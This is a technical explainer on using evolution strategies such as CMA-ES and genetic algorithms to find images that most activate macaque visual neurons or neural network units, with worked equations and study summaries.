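# Evolution strategies for finding the images that most activate a neuron or network unit

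## What activation maximisation is and why it is sometimes done without gradients

Activation maximisation is a method for studying what one component of a visual system responds to. The experimenter searches for the image that makes the component respond as strongly as possible, then looks at that image. The component may be a living neuron in an animal's visual cortex or a unit in a neural network, which means a single artificial neuron or a channel (a channel applies one filter across the whole picture). The response is a single number, either the unit's activation, which the network computes for each image, or the neuron's firing rate over a fixed window of time after the image appears on a screen. Researchers who treat the winning image as a picture of what the unit or neuron detects are doing feature visualisation, and this interpretation can be wrong even when the search succeeds.

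A simpler approach is to show the system a large collection of photographs and keep the ones with the highest responses. But if a photograph of a lawn mower on grass excites a unit, the experimenter cannot tell whether the mower or the grass did it, an example given in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016). Collections are also finite, so they may lack the images that would excite the unit most. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested a unit that signals "goldfish" in CaffeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The best of 10,000 random photographs gave an activation of 30.67, and the best of more than 1.4 million gave 40.55. A search that built and tried 10,000 images of its own reached 72.42. This is one unit, but random sampling did poorly in general, with the best response growing only about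 as fast as the logarithm of the number of photographs.

### From pixels to latent codes

In an artificial network, calculus does the searching. Write $x$ for the image, as a long list of pixel values, and $f(x)$ for the unit's activation. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, who credit Erhan and colleagues (2009) with the idea, give the update as

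$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

The gradient $\partial f/\partial x$ gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Backpropagation computes this gradient. Engineers use the same procedure to train networks, but here the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes. The experimenter starts from a random image and repeats the update until the activation stops rising, usually at a local maximum rather than the best possible image.

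Without further constraints, the result tends to look like coloured noise. A 256-by-256 colour image has 196,608 pixel values, and the gradient update can change each one independently of its neighbours. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the noise to the gradient, which often has large high-frequency components, meaning changes that alternate from one pixel to the next. Networks are sensitive to these changes even though natural images contain little such variation. Many small changes of this kind together produce a high activation without forming a visible object. Attackers exploit the same sensitivity when they alter a photograph imperceptibly to make a network misclassify it.

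Researchers first tried to reduce the noise with hand-made rules, which blurred the image as it developed, penalised differences between adjacent pixels, or shifted the image slightly between steps. Nguyen and colleagues replaced these rules with a generator, a trained network $G$ that turns a vector of numbers, the latent code $z$, into an image. The set of all images a generator can produce is its image manifold. Their search changed the code rather than the pixels directly, and the unit responded to the image that the generator produced from it.

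They took their generator from Dosovitskiy and Brox, who had trained it to reconstruct photographs from fc6, a late layer of CaffeNet that represents each image as 4,096 numbers. Training rewarded reconstructions that matched the original, produced similar features when fed through CaffeNet, and were hard for a second network to distinguish from real photographs. This generator, now usually called DeePSim, became the main one used in experiments on neurons. It can also produce images that don't look like realistic photographs. As *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains, codes not used in training can yield patterns that resemble no particular object, which is useful when nobody knows in advance what a neuron responds to.

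With a generator in place, the problem takes the form that the rest of the field works with:

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}\big[f(G(z))\big]$$

Here $G(z)$ is the image, $f(G(z))$ is the response to it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over repeated showings of the same image. The average matters for a neuron because its response varies between showings, but it changes nothing for a unit in an ordinary network, which returns the same activation every time. The solution $z^{*}$ is the code whose image has the highest average response.

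Nguyen and colleagues still used gradients to solve their version of the problem. They ran backpropagation from the unit to the image and on through the generator to the code, subtracted a small penalty for long codes (0.005 times the code's length), and clipped each entry to a range they had measured on real photographs. The images were far more recognisable than earlier ones, but the restriction also meant that picture quality fell as the architecture of the network under study became less like CaffeNet's. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

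### When there is no gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient of the response with respect to the latent code is a product of two factors. The first is how the image changes with the code, which the experimenter can always compute because the generator is an ordinary network on their own computer. The second is $\partial f/\partial x$, how the response changes with the image. Without this second factor, the experimenter cannot use gradient ascent.

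The gradient is unavailable for a living neuron because an electrode records spikes, and nobody has the equations that link them to pixels. It is also unavailable for a network behind an interface that accepts images and returns only outputs. In a spiking network, a unit fires when an internal quantity crosses a threshold, so its output stays flat and then jumps, and the exact derivative is zero or undefined. Most of the published work concerns living neurons, with convolutional network units serving as stand-ins. Xiao and Kreiman, for instance, tested their method on such units and deliberately ignored the gradients, which they could have computed.

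Estimating the gradient by slightly changing each entry of the code in turn and measuring the response usually takes more images than an experiment can show. With 4,096 entries, a single step needs 4,097 images, one per entry and one for the starting point. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran sessions of 10 to 60 blocks with 25 to 40 images per block, or roughly 250 to 2,400 images in total. The monkey has to keep its gaze still throughout, which limits how long a session can last.

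The scores are also noisy, because a neuron responds differently to different showings of the same image. Wang and Ponce showed each image only once, for a tenth of a second. If the noise is independent from one showing to the next, averaging four showings halves it, but the search can then try only a quarter as many images. A small change to one entry of the code will often change the response by less than this noise, so even 4,097 images would give a poor estimate of the gradient. A method can still work if it makes larger changes to many entries at once and learns from which images scored higher than others.

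### Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies

Two families of methods work this way, and researchers sometimes use the word "evolution" for both. In each, the computer chooses a batch of latent codes, the generator turns each code into an image, and the response of the unit or neuron to each image is its score. The computer then uses the scores to choose the next batch. The families differ in what they carry over from one batch to the next.

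A genetic algorithm carries a population of individual codes from one generation to the next. It favours codes with high scores, makes new ones by taking some entries from one parent and the rest from another (recombination), and changes a few entries at random (mutation). The codes are like forty hikers on a foggy hillside, where height stands for the response and each hiker can read only an altimeter. The highest few stay where they are, and newcomers take positions that combine the east–west coordinate of one successful hiker with the north–south coordinate of another, plus a small random shift.

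An evolution strategy keeps a probability distribution from one round to the next. In each round, it samples a batch of codes from the distribution, ranks them by score, moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones and discards the batch. It can also change how widely the distribution spreads, and in which directions.

Recombination can fail on the hillside if the high ground is a narrow diagonal ridge. Suppose two hikers stand on the ridge, one at (1, 1) and the other at (5, 5). A newcomer who takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other ends up at (1, 5), well off the ridge. Mixing works best when each entry of the code contributes to the score independently of the others. The short technical note *Optimizer Development for Online Neural Activity Maximization* objects that genetic algorithms assume the "genes" have nearly additive effects, which is a poor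 approximation for an image generator, where entries interact. It argues that an evolution strategy should instead produce batches whose images differ enough for their ranking to be informative but resemble the previous batch enough to keep its gains. The argument is plausible, but experiments comparing the methods are needed to measure the predicted advantage.

### From drawn shapes to generated images

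Neuroscientists were running such searches on living neurons before image generators existed. In *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex*, Yamane, Carlson and colleagues (2008) used an evolutionary procedure to choose three-dimensional shapes to show neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a late visual stage that processes objects. In *A sparse object coding scheme in area V4*, Carlson, Rasquinha and colleagues (2011) used a similar procedure for neurons at an intermediate stage, with outlines instead of solid shapes. Across 165 neurons, they found a strong bias towards outlines with sharp convex or concave bends.

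These searches explored a space of shapes that the experimenters had defined with a set of parameters. Because the parameters describe features such as curvature and orientation, a person can state and test the result. But a neuron may respond best to an image that the parameters cannot express, and the search will then return the best available shape without any sign that a better image exists outside the space.

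Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, removed most of that restriction by replacing the drawn shapes with the DeePSim generator. They recorded from macaques and searched with a genetic algorithm. Each session began with 40 latent codes that produced grey textures. The score was the number of spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, minus the background rate. The ten best codes went into the next generation unchanged, and the other thirty came from recombination and mutation. Higher-scoring codes were more likely to be parents. Each child took about three quarters of its entries from one parent and a quarter from the other, and each entry then had a one-in-four chance of a random change. Sessions lasted one to three hours and ran for up to 250 generations. The team did little to tune these settings.

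The search worked in 45 of 46 experiments on the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys, with responses to the generated images rising significantly over the session. Responses to a fixed set of reference images, mixed in as a control, mostly held steady or fell slightly, so a general rise in the neurons' excitability does not explain the gain. It is less clear that the generated images activate neurons more than natural ones do. The highest responses to the two kinds of image differed significantly in only 25 of the 46 experiments, although the generated image produced the higher response in 24 of those.

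Ponce and colleagues also tested the search on neurons in primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage, where they could check the results independently. These neurons respond to edges at particular angles, and an experimenter can measure the preferred angle with simple striped patterns. In six experiments, the angles present in the evolved images correlated with the separately measured preferences at 0.59 on average, against 0.01 for shuffled pairings. The sample is small and comes from one animal, but it is direct evidence that the search found a real property of the neurons. There is no comparable check for inferotemporal neurons. For one of them, the search produced a brown object topped by a rounder pink or brown region with small dark spots on three separate days, and the natural images that activated the neuron most included several of monkeys' heads and torsos. Ponce and colleagues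 left open whether images like this were the best possible for the neuron, and whether a neuron must have a single best image.

Later work replaced the genetic algorithm with CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which samples codes from a Gaussian distribution and adjusts its mean, spread and shape based on their scores. Wang and Ponce still used CMA-ES in their 2026 study of neurons at early, intermediate and late stages of the macaque visual pathway. This continuity is partly due to overlap between the research teams. Ponce led the 2019 experiments, and Xiao and Kreiman, who tested the method on network units, were also on that team. Much of the evidence on how well these searches work therefore comes from a small group of collaborators.

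## Setting up the search: target, score, starting images and budget

### Searching on the neuron or on a model of it

An experimenter who cannot obtain a neuron's gradient can build a model of the neuron and use the model's gradient instead. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review article, describes the usual procedure. The experimenter shows natural images to the animal, records the neuron's responses and trains a convolutional network to predict them. The experimenter then optimises an image to produce a high predicted response from the network, shows it to the animal and checks whether the real neuron fires as much as predicted.

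The main advantage is the number of images that can be tested. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes screening 1.2 million photographs for the ones that most and least activate neurons in V4, an intermediate stage of the macaque visual pathway, and optimising images from several random starting points. Showing a monkey that many photographs at four per second would take 83 hours without a break.

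The best image for the model may not be the best one for the neuron. Optimisation maximises the predicted response, and the resulting image may be unlike any in the training data, where nothing has corrected the model's errors. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reduces this risk by discarding neurons that the models predict badly. A neuron stayed in the study if its average responses to held-out images correlated with the predictions at more than 0.4. In primary visual cortex (V1), 84% of the neurons passed, but in V4 only 52% did. The threshold is fairly lenient, since a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to about 16% of the variance in the responses. A model can also predict responses to ordinary held-out images well and still be wrong about an image optimised to maximise its output.

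So an image optimized on a model has to be tested on the neuron itself. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, ran this test in V4 and found that images made with a network model drove the targeted sites beyond their naturally occurring levels of activity. They describe the method as "not yet perfect", but their result shows that an image optimized on a model can also strongly activate a living neuron.

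Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, object to searching directly because closed-loop genetic algorithms "require extensive repeated measurements". They study people with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygenation in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The signal takes several seconds to rise and fall, so searching through thousands of images would be very slow. Instead, they fitted a linear model to about 78,000 features per video frame, taken from a network trained on photographs, and ran 2,500 steps of gradient ascent. They then showed the resulting images to two people. In four of five brain regions, the images made for that region produced the highest response, but the difference was significant in three regions for one person and in only one for the other.

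For electrode recordings, the objection is weaker. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, put a typical direct search at 1,000 to 3,000 images, which takes 20 to 40 minutes. Fitting a model sometimes takes more measurements than that. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* uses V4 recordings in which monkeys saw each of 640 natural images 31 to 51 times, or about 20,000 to 33,000 presentations. But an electrode array records many neurons at once, and the same data can be used to fit a model of each one, whereas a direct search usually serves one target and has to be repeated for the next. Direct search therefore seems more efficient for an experimenter interested in a few neurons, and a fitted model for one who wants to describe hundreds.

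There is less evidence on which approach finds the better image. Ponce and colleagues reported that their evolved images excited neurons more than images optimised on convolutional models of neurons. But they had developed the direct method themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, describe a similar choice in computer security, where someone attacking a network with hidden weights can either query it directly or train a substitute and attack that. They cite work arguing that the direct attack needs fewer queries and avoids having to transfer the result back to the target. That work concerns tiny changes to an existing image, so the argument may not apply to neurons.

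Researchers can also combine searches on neurons with searches on fitted models. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* reports using an evolutionary algorithm to search on fitted models of the human amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. Wang and Ponce (2026) searched on the neurons first, then fitted a model to the images and responses from each search. They optimised new images on that model to bring out the features that had mattered most.

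### The XDream loop

XDream, the method that Xiao and Kreiman tested on network units, searches on the target directly. It repeatedly turns latent codes into images, scores the images and uses the scores to produce a new batch of codes. The optimiser receives no other information from the target. In Xiao and Kreiman's published code, the recording system writes its data to a file and a scoring function reads it, so a laboratory with different equipment may only need to replace that function.

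The score can also measure something other than one neuron's response. Xiao and Kreiman list the synchrony of nearby neurons and the power in a frequency band of the electrical signal as alternatives, provided that the computer can calculate them for each image in real time. Ponce and colleagues tried the average response across an array of up to 32 recording sites. In three monkeys, this search raised the firing rate at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites. An image can raise the average without raising every neuron's response, so an image evolved for a population is weaker evidence about any one neuron in it.

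XDream can run with several optimisers, but its default is a genetic algorithm. In Xiao and Kreiman's 2019 version, the chance that code $i$ becomes a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \exp\!\left(\frac{s\,(y_i - y_{\min})}{\mathrm{sd}(y)}\right)$$

where $y_i$ is the code's score, $y_{\min}$ is the lowest score in the batch, $\mathrm{sd}(y)$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $s$ controls how strongly the algorithm favours high scores. With their default of $s = 2$, a code that scores one standard deviation above another is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to become a parent. Dividing by the standard deviation means that the formula works equally well for spike counts and for activations on an arbitrary scale.

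Each child took half of its entries from each parent, and half of its entries then received a random change. These settings did not matter much, although the search failed with extreme values, such as a population of one or no mutation. Changing the share of entries from each parent had little effect, and Xiao and Kreiman concluded that recombination is not essential. This fits the objection that entries of a latent code interact too much for mixing to help.

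For example, a search targeting the goldfish unit in CaffeNet began with 20 random codes and ran for 500 generations of 20 images, or 10,000 images in total. The activation rose quickly and levelled off at around generation 300. The best image in the last generation reached an activation of 72.42, 79% higher than that of the best photograph in the collection of more than 1.4 million, although the search had tried fewer than 1% as many images. Xiao and Kreiman call an image that beats every photograph in the collection a super stimulus. They repeated the test with 100 units from each of four CaffeNet layers, and in all four the optimised images produced significantly higher activations than the best photographs.

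### Where to start

The 20 starting codes for the goldfish unit were random, so a different draw might have led to a different result. Xiao and Kreiman repeated their searches from ten other random sets. The average change in final activation was about zero, with a standard deviation below 10%. The final images differed in their pixels but had similar colours and shapes. One random start is therefore enough to estimate how strongly a unit can respond, although several would give a better idea of which parts of the image matter.

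They also tried starting from photographs. For each unit, they took the 20 photographs with the highest activations in the collection, 20 from the middle and the 20 with the lowest. They converted these to latent codes in two ways. One adjusted a code step by step until the generated image matched the photograph's pixels. The other passed the photograph through CaffeNet and used its activations at fc6 as the code, since the generator had been trained to reverse that step.

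Starting from the best photographs made no significant difference in conv2, an early layer. It helped in the deeper layers, and helped more with the second conversion. Xiao and Kreiman measured the gain as the rise in relative activation (the activation divided by that of the best photograph) for each step from worst to middle to best. With the fc6 conversion, the gain was 0.11 in conv4, 0.24 in fc6 and 0.35 in fc8, the final layer. Starting from the middle or worst photographs gave about the same result as starting at random.

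These gains are of little practical use for a neuron, because nobody knows which 20 of 1.4 million photographs excite it most. But if better starting images lead to higher final activation, the search from a random start had not reached the maximum. Xiao and Kreiman accept this in their 2019 version, and suggest that units in deeper layers are more selective and so harder to optimise within 10,000 images.

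### Other layers, architectures and training sets

The generator may also have contributed to the goldfish result, since DeePSim's training on CaffeNet features might make CaffeNet units unusually easy targets. Xiao and Kreiman therefore tested 100 units from each of four layers in five other networks, two from the ResNet family and three from the Inception family. The optimised images beat the best of 10,000 random photographs in 18 of these 20 layers. The difference was not significant in the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The optimised images also beat the best photograph in the full collection in every layer except those two.

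The search also worked with a different training set. PlacesCNN has the same architecture as CaffeNet but was trained on photographs of scenes rather than objects, and XDream found super stimuli in all four PlacesCNN layers that Xiao and Kreiman tested. When they trained a generator on scenes and used it on CaffeNet, it worked about as well as the original generator.

All of these targets are convolutional networks trained on photographs, so they are more like one another than like a monkey's brain. XDream's failures on network units were in early layers, but searches on neurons failed more often at a later stage. In Wang and Ponce's 2026 study, searches with DeePSim succeeded in all 10 sessions in V1 and in 37 of 38 in V4, but in only 67 of 106 in posterior inferotemporal cortex, which is a later stage. They counted a search as successful if the firing rate in two consecutive blocks rose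 significantly above that in the first two. Tests on networks are a reasonable guide to whether the method can work at all, but they do not predict which neurons will be difficult.

### What noise costs

Xiao and Kreiman imitated the variability of a neuron's responses by treating a unit's activation as the expected number of spikes and drawing the score from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts. If the expected count is $\lambda$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and the noise relative to the response is

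$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

so a neuron that fires more is relatively less noisy. They scaled the activations so that a good image, defined as the expected best of 2,500 random photographs, produced about 20 spikes. A neuron firing at 100 spikes per second would produce that many in 200 milliseconds. The standard deviation is then about 4.5 spikes, or 22% of the response. With 5 spikes for a good image, it is 45%.

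The optimiser has to work with unreliable rankings when each image is shown only once. Suppose one image produces a 20% higher response than another on average. If the weaker image averages 20 spikes, the better image will score higher about 70% of the time. If the weaker image averages 5 spikes, the better image will score higher only about 56% of the time and lower about a third of the time, with ties in the rest.

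Despite the noise, the genetic algorithm beat random photographs at 20 spikes in four of the five layers tested, all except fc8 in CaffeNet. It significantly beat the best photograph in the collection in only two layers, conv4 and fc6, compared with all five without noise. Even at 5 spikes, when repeated responses to the same images correlated at only 0.08, it found super stimuli for about half the units in every layer tested except fc8. Other optimisers performed worse with noise in most layers, and one that estimated the gradient from small differences often failed to find good images.

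Those searches had a budget of 10,000 images. Wang and Ponce's 2022 tests on network units used a budget of 3,000, which is closer to what is feasible in a neuron experiment. They replaced Poisson noise with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was 20% or 50% of the activation, roughly matching the Poisson noise in responses of 20 and 5 spikes. They scored each search by measuring the winning image's activation without noise and dividing it by the highest activation that any search had reached for that unit. For units in the final layer of AlexNet, CMA-ES averaged 0.73 without noise, 0.46 with 20% noise and 0.32 with 50%. In conv2, the average fell from 0.77 without noise to 0.63 and 0.55 at the same noise levels. Noise therefore lowered the score more in the final layer, and a search on a noisy, highly selective neuron will probably stop well short of the neuron's maximum.

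In 2019, Xiao and Kreiman compared showing each image several times and averaging the responses with showing more new images, keeping the total fixed at 10,000 presentations. Repeats helped only the method based on small differences, which did best with three showings of each image. The genetic algorithm did better with new images than with repeats. The 2019 version used a cruder noise model, which took the raw activation as the spike count and so made some layers much noisier than others. The result still supports the practice in recent neuron experiments of showing every image once.

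### A session with a living neuron

In their 2022 study, Wang and Ponce recorded from two macaques with electrode arrays implanted in the visual cortex. Software detected the spikes on each electrode as they occurred and sorted them by source. A source may be one neuron or several neighbouring neurons that the software cannot separate, and most recordings in the 2026 study were of such groups. An image that excites a group may reflect the preferences of several cells.

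Next, they mapped the receptive field, the part of the visual field where an image affects the neuron. They flashed an image at points on a grid and noted where the neuron fired above its baseline rate. They chose a responsive neuron with a clear receptive field as the target and centred all later images on that field. The search needs a responsive neuron because if none of the starting images produces spikes, every score is zero and the optimiser cannot rank the images.

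Each image then appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 150. The score was the number of spikes between 50 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. The delay allows for the time signals take to travel from the eye to the cortex, and the window closes 50 milliseconds before the next image arrives. The choice of window also helps define the target. In 2026, Wang and Ponce found that neurons in posterior inferotemporal cortex at first responded more to texture-like images and later shifted towards object-like ones, so a search that counted only early spikes might well produce a different picture.

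The main settings have changed little since the first experiments with DeePSim:

| | Ponce and colleagues, 2019 | Wang and Ponce, 2022 | Wang and Ponce, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting images | 40 grey textures | 40 textures, converted to latent codes | 30 images from short latent codes |
| Image on, then blank | 100 ms, then 100–200 ms | 100 ms, then 150 ms | 100 ms, then 150 ms |
| Window for the score | 70–200 ms, minus background | 50–200 ms | 50–200 ms |
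| Length of search | up to 250 rounds | 20–80 rounds | 10–60 rounds |

In the 2026 study, the monkey saw three to five images per trial while keeping its gaze within one degree of a fixed point. The experimenters showed the same ten reference images among the generated ones throughout, so they could detect drift in the recording. They stopped when the response levelled off, and later excluded unstable sessions and those with fewer than 15 blocks, leaving 154 of 170 sessions. In the 2022 study, they also stopped if the response had not risen from its starting level. To compare two searches on the same neuron, they mixed the images from both so that a shift in the electrode would affect both equally.

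At 250 milliseconds per image, 3,000 images would take only 12.5 minutes. Wang and Ponce report 20 to 40 minutes for 1,000 to 3,000 images, or 50 to 75 images a minute, which is less than a third of the maximum rate. At that pace, the 10,000 images in Xiao and Kreiman's tests would take between two and a quarter and three and a half hours. Ponce and colleagues did run sessions of up to three hours, so this is possible, but it is at the upper end of what a monkey will tolerate. The goldfish search levelled off only after about 6,000 images, twice Wang and Ponce's maximum. XDream's results on network units are therefore probably optimistic for a typical neuron experiment, where the optimiser can try fewer images than a DeePSim code has entries.

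## How CMA-ES proposes and improves images, step by step

CMA-ES draws a batch of latent codes from a Gaussian distribution, ranks them by score, and uses the ranking to adjust the distribution before drawing the next batch. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the standard equations, which appear below with $z$ for a latent code. Hansen minimises a function, so a researcher seeking the highest activation ranks the codes from highest to lowest score instead.

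Three quantities describe the distribution. The mean $m$ is a latent code at the centre of the search. The step size $\sigma$ is a number that scales how far the new codes fall from $m$. The covariance matrix $C$ gives the distribution its shape. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual entries of the code, and its other entries describe which pairs tend to rise and fall together. The search starts with $C = I$, the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first codes spread equally in every direction. The experimenter chooses the initial $m$ and $\sigma$.

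As a small example, suppose a code has two entries instead of 4,096, each generation has four codes, and the search starts from $m = (0, 0)$ with $\sigma = 1$ and $C = I$.

### Sampling, ranking and moving the mean

Let $\lambda$ now stand for the number of codes in a generation. CMA-ES draws each code as

$$z_k = m + \sigma y_k, \qquad y_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad k = 1, \dots, \lambda$$

where $y_k$ is the step from the mean to the code, before scaling by $\sigma$. The score of each code is $f(G(z_k))$, the response to its image. In the example, suppose the codes (1, 0.5), (0.2, 1), (−0.6, 0.4) and (−0.9, −1.1) produce activations of 12, 9, 5 and 2.

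CMA-ES keeps the best $\mu$ codes, normally half of them, and takes their weighted average as the new mean:

$$m \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, z_{i:\lambda}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\ln\frac{\lambda+1}{2} - \ln i}{\sum_{j=1}^{\mu}\left(\ln\frac{\lambda+1}{2} - \ln j\right)}$$

Here $z_{i:\lambda}$ is the code with the $i$-th highest score. With four codes, the numerators for the top two are $\ln 2.5 = 0.916$ and $\ln 2.5 - \ln 2 = 0.223$. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.804 and 0.196, so the new mean is

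$$0.804 \times (1,\ 0.5) + 0.196 \times (0.2,\ 1) \approx (0.84,\ 0.60)$$

This calculation uses the activations only to rank the images. If they had been 1,200, 900, 500 and 200, or 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 and 0, the mean would have moved to the same place. As Hansen points out, any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the search unchanged. The same settings can therefore work for a unit with an activation of 70 and a neuron that fires 20 spikes. XDream's genetic algorithm is also unaffected by the scale of the scores, but replacing the spike counts with their square roots would change its behavior.

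Ranking has two other advantages for work on neurons. A single freak response has limited effect, because the top code in a generation of 40 gets about 17% of the weight however high its score. Slow drift in the neuron's excitability also does little harm if it affects the whole batch alike, because CMA-ES compares codes only within a generation.

The drawback is that CMA-ES ignores how much better one image is than another. Suttorp, Hansen and Igel (2009) acknowledge in *Efficient Covariance Matrix Update for Variable Metric Evolution Strategies* that methods which use the values themselves are typically about ten times as fast on noise-free quadratic functions. A neuron's responses are very different from such functions.

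### Adapting the step size

If the mean keeps moving in the same direction, larger steps would cover the same distance in fewer generations. If it moves back and forth, the steps are too large. CMA-ES measures this with an evolution path $p_\sigma$, a running sum of the mean's recent moves in which older moves count for less. Write $\langle y \rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_{i:\lambda}$ for the latest move, before scaling by $\sigma$. The path starts at zero, and each generation updates it:

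$$p_\sigma \leftarrow (1 - c_\sigma)\,p_\sigma + b_\sigma\, C^{-1/2}\langle y \rangle, \qquad b_\sigma = \sqrt{\mu_{\text{eff}}\, c_\sigma(2 - c_\sigma)}$$

The constant $c_\sigma$ sets how quickly old moves fade from the path. The number $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum w_i^2$ is the effective number of codes contributing to the move. It equals $\mu$ when all weights are equal and is smaller otherwise. Multiplying by $C^{-1/2}$ undoes the stretching of the distribution, so the path's expected length is the same in every direction. The factor $b_\sigma$ sets the scale so that, with random scores, the path would eventually behave like a draw from a standard Gaussian.

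CMA-ES then compares the length of the path with the average length of such a draw, $E\lVert\mathcal{N}(0, I)\rVert$, which is 1.253 in two dimensions and about 64 in 4,096:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\!\left(\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\lVert p_\sigma \rVert}{E\lVert\mathcal{N}(0, I)\rVert} - 1\right)\right)$$

A long path raises $\sigma$ and a short one lowers it, with the damping constant $d_\sigma$ limiting the change. In the example, $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 1.46$, $c_\sigma = 0.409$ and $d_\sigma = 1.409$. The path becomes (0.82, 0.58), with a length of 1.008. This is 19.6% below 1.253, so

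$$\sigma \leftarrow 1 \times \exp(0.290 \times (-0.196)) \approx 0.945$$

Unless the early moves are unusually long, $\sigma$ will shrink at the start of a search whatever the scores are, because the path starts at zero and one move can bring it only part of the way to its normal length. The decrease therefore doesn't show that the first steps were too large. Scaled by $\sqrt{\mu_{\text{eff}}}$ alone, the move has a length of 1.249, almost exactly the average for random scores.

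Noise is a more serious problem, because Hansen warns that this method fails to find nearly optimal step sizes when the scores are very noisy. If noise alone determined the ranking, the update would not tend to raise or lower $\ln\sigma$ once the path had reached its normal length, so the step size would carry no information about the neuron.

### Adapting the shape

CMA-ES keeps another path, $p_c$, for the covariance matrix. It has the same form but leaves out $C^{-1/2}$, because here the direction and stretching of the moves are what the algorithm has to learn:

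$$p_c \leftarrow (1 - c_c)\,p_c + b_c\,\langle y \rangle, \qquad b_c = \sqrt{\mu_{\text{eff}}\, c_c(2 - c_c)}$$

Hansen's full version skips the new term when $p_\sigma$ is very long, which stops $C$ from stretching too fast while $\sigma$ is still far too small. The matrix then changes as follows:

$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\,C + c_1\, p_c p_c^{\mathsf T} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_{i:\lambda}\, y_{i:\lambda}^{\mathsf T}$$

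Multiplying a vector by its own transpose gives a matrix with variance only in that vector's direction. Adding a little of this matrix to $C$ makes future steps along that line more likely. The term with $p_c$ is called the rank-one update because it adds variance in one direction, and the sum is called the rank-$\mu$ update because it can add variance in up to $\mu$ directions. Using both terms helps because $yy^{\mathsf T}$ is the same for $y$ and $-y$, so the rank-$\mu$ term is the same for steady progress as for moves back and forth. In the rank-one term, opposite moves cancel in the path $p_c$ before it is multiplied by its transpose. According to Hansen, the rank-one term matters most in small populations and the rank-$\mu$ term in large ones.

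This form uses only positive weights. Since 2016, Hansen's default has also given negative weights to the worse half of the codes when updating $C$, which removes variance in the directions of bad steps.

In the example, $c_c = 0.634$, $c_1 = 0.162$ and $c_\mu = 0.017$, and the path becomes $p_c = (0.948, 0.672)$. The new matrix is

$$C \approx 0.821\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + 0.162\begin{pmatrix}0.899 & 0.638\\ 0.638 & 0.452\end{pmatrix} + 0.017\begin{pmatrix}0.812 & 0.441\\ 0.441 & 0.397\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.98 & 0.11\\ 0.11 & 0.90\end{pmatrix}$$

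The round cloud has become an ellipse about 13% longer than it is wide, and its long axis points almost exactly in the direction the mean moved. After scaling by the new $\sigma$, the standard deviation is 0.97 along that axis and 0.86 across it. The next generation's four codes are drawn from this distribution, centred on (0.84, 0.60). The off-diagonal entry of 0.11 in the covariance matrix means the two numbers in a code now tend to rise together. Over enough such generations, CMA-ES can learn to search along a diagonal ridge, whereas recombination in a genetic algorithm would produce codes on either side of it.

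CMA-ES measures the steps $y_i$ from the old mean. If it measured them from the new mean, the two best codes would differ from it only along the line that joins them, which lies at about 67 degrees to the direction of progress, so the update would mostly stretch the ellipse sideways. Hansen shows that on a simple slope, measuring from the new mean quickly removes variance in the uphill direction, so the search can stall before it reaches a peak.

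### What changes with 4,096 entries

Hansen's default constants depend only on the number of entries in a code, $n$, and on $\mu_{\text{eff}}$. They are very different for a DeePSim code:

| Constant | Default formula | $n = 2$, 4 codes | $n = 4{,}096$, 40 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ | $1/\sum w_i^2$ | 1.46 | 11.3 |
| $c_\sigma$ | $\frac{\mu_{\text{eff}} + 2}{n + \mu_{\text{eff}} + 5}$ | 0.409 | 0.0032 |
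| $d_\sigma$ (when $\mu_{\text{eff}} \le n + 2$) | $1 + c_\sigma$ | 1.409 | 1.003 |
| $c_c$ | $\frac{4 + \mu_{\text{eff}}/n}{n + 4 + 2\mu_{\text{eff}}/n}$ | 0.634 | 0.00098 |
| $c_1$ | $\frac{2}{(n + 1.3)^2 + \mu_{\text{eff}}}$ | 0.162 | 0.00000012 |
| $c_\mu$ (at most $1 - c_1$) | $\frac{2(\mu_{\text{eff}} - 2 + 1/\mu_{\text{eff}})}{(n + 2)^2 + \mu_{\text{eff}}}$ | 0.017 | 0.0000011 |

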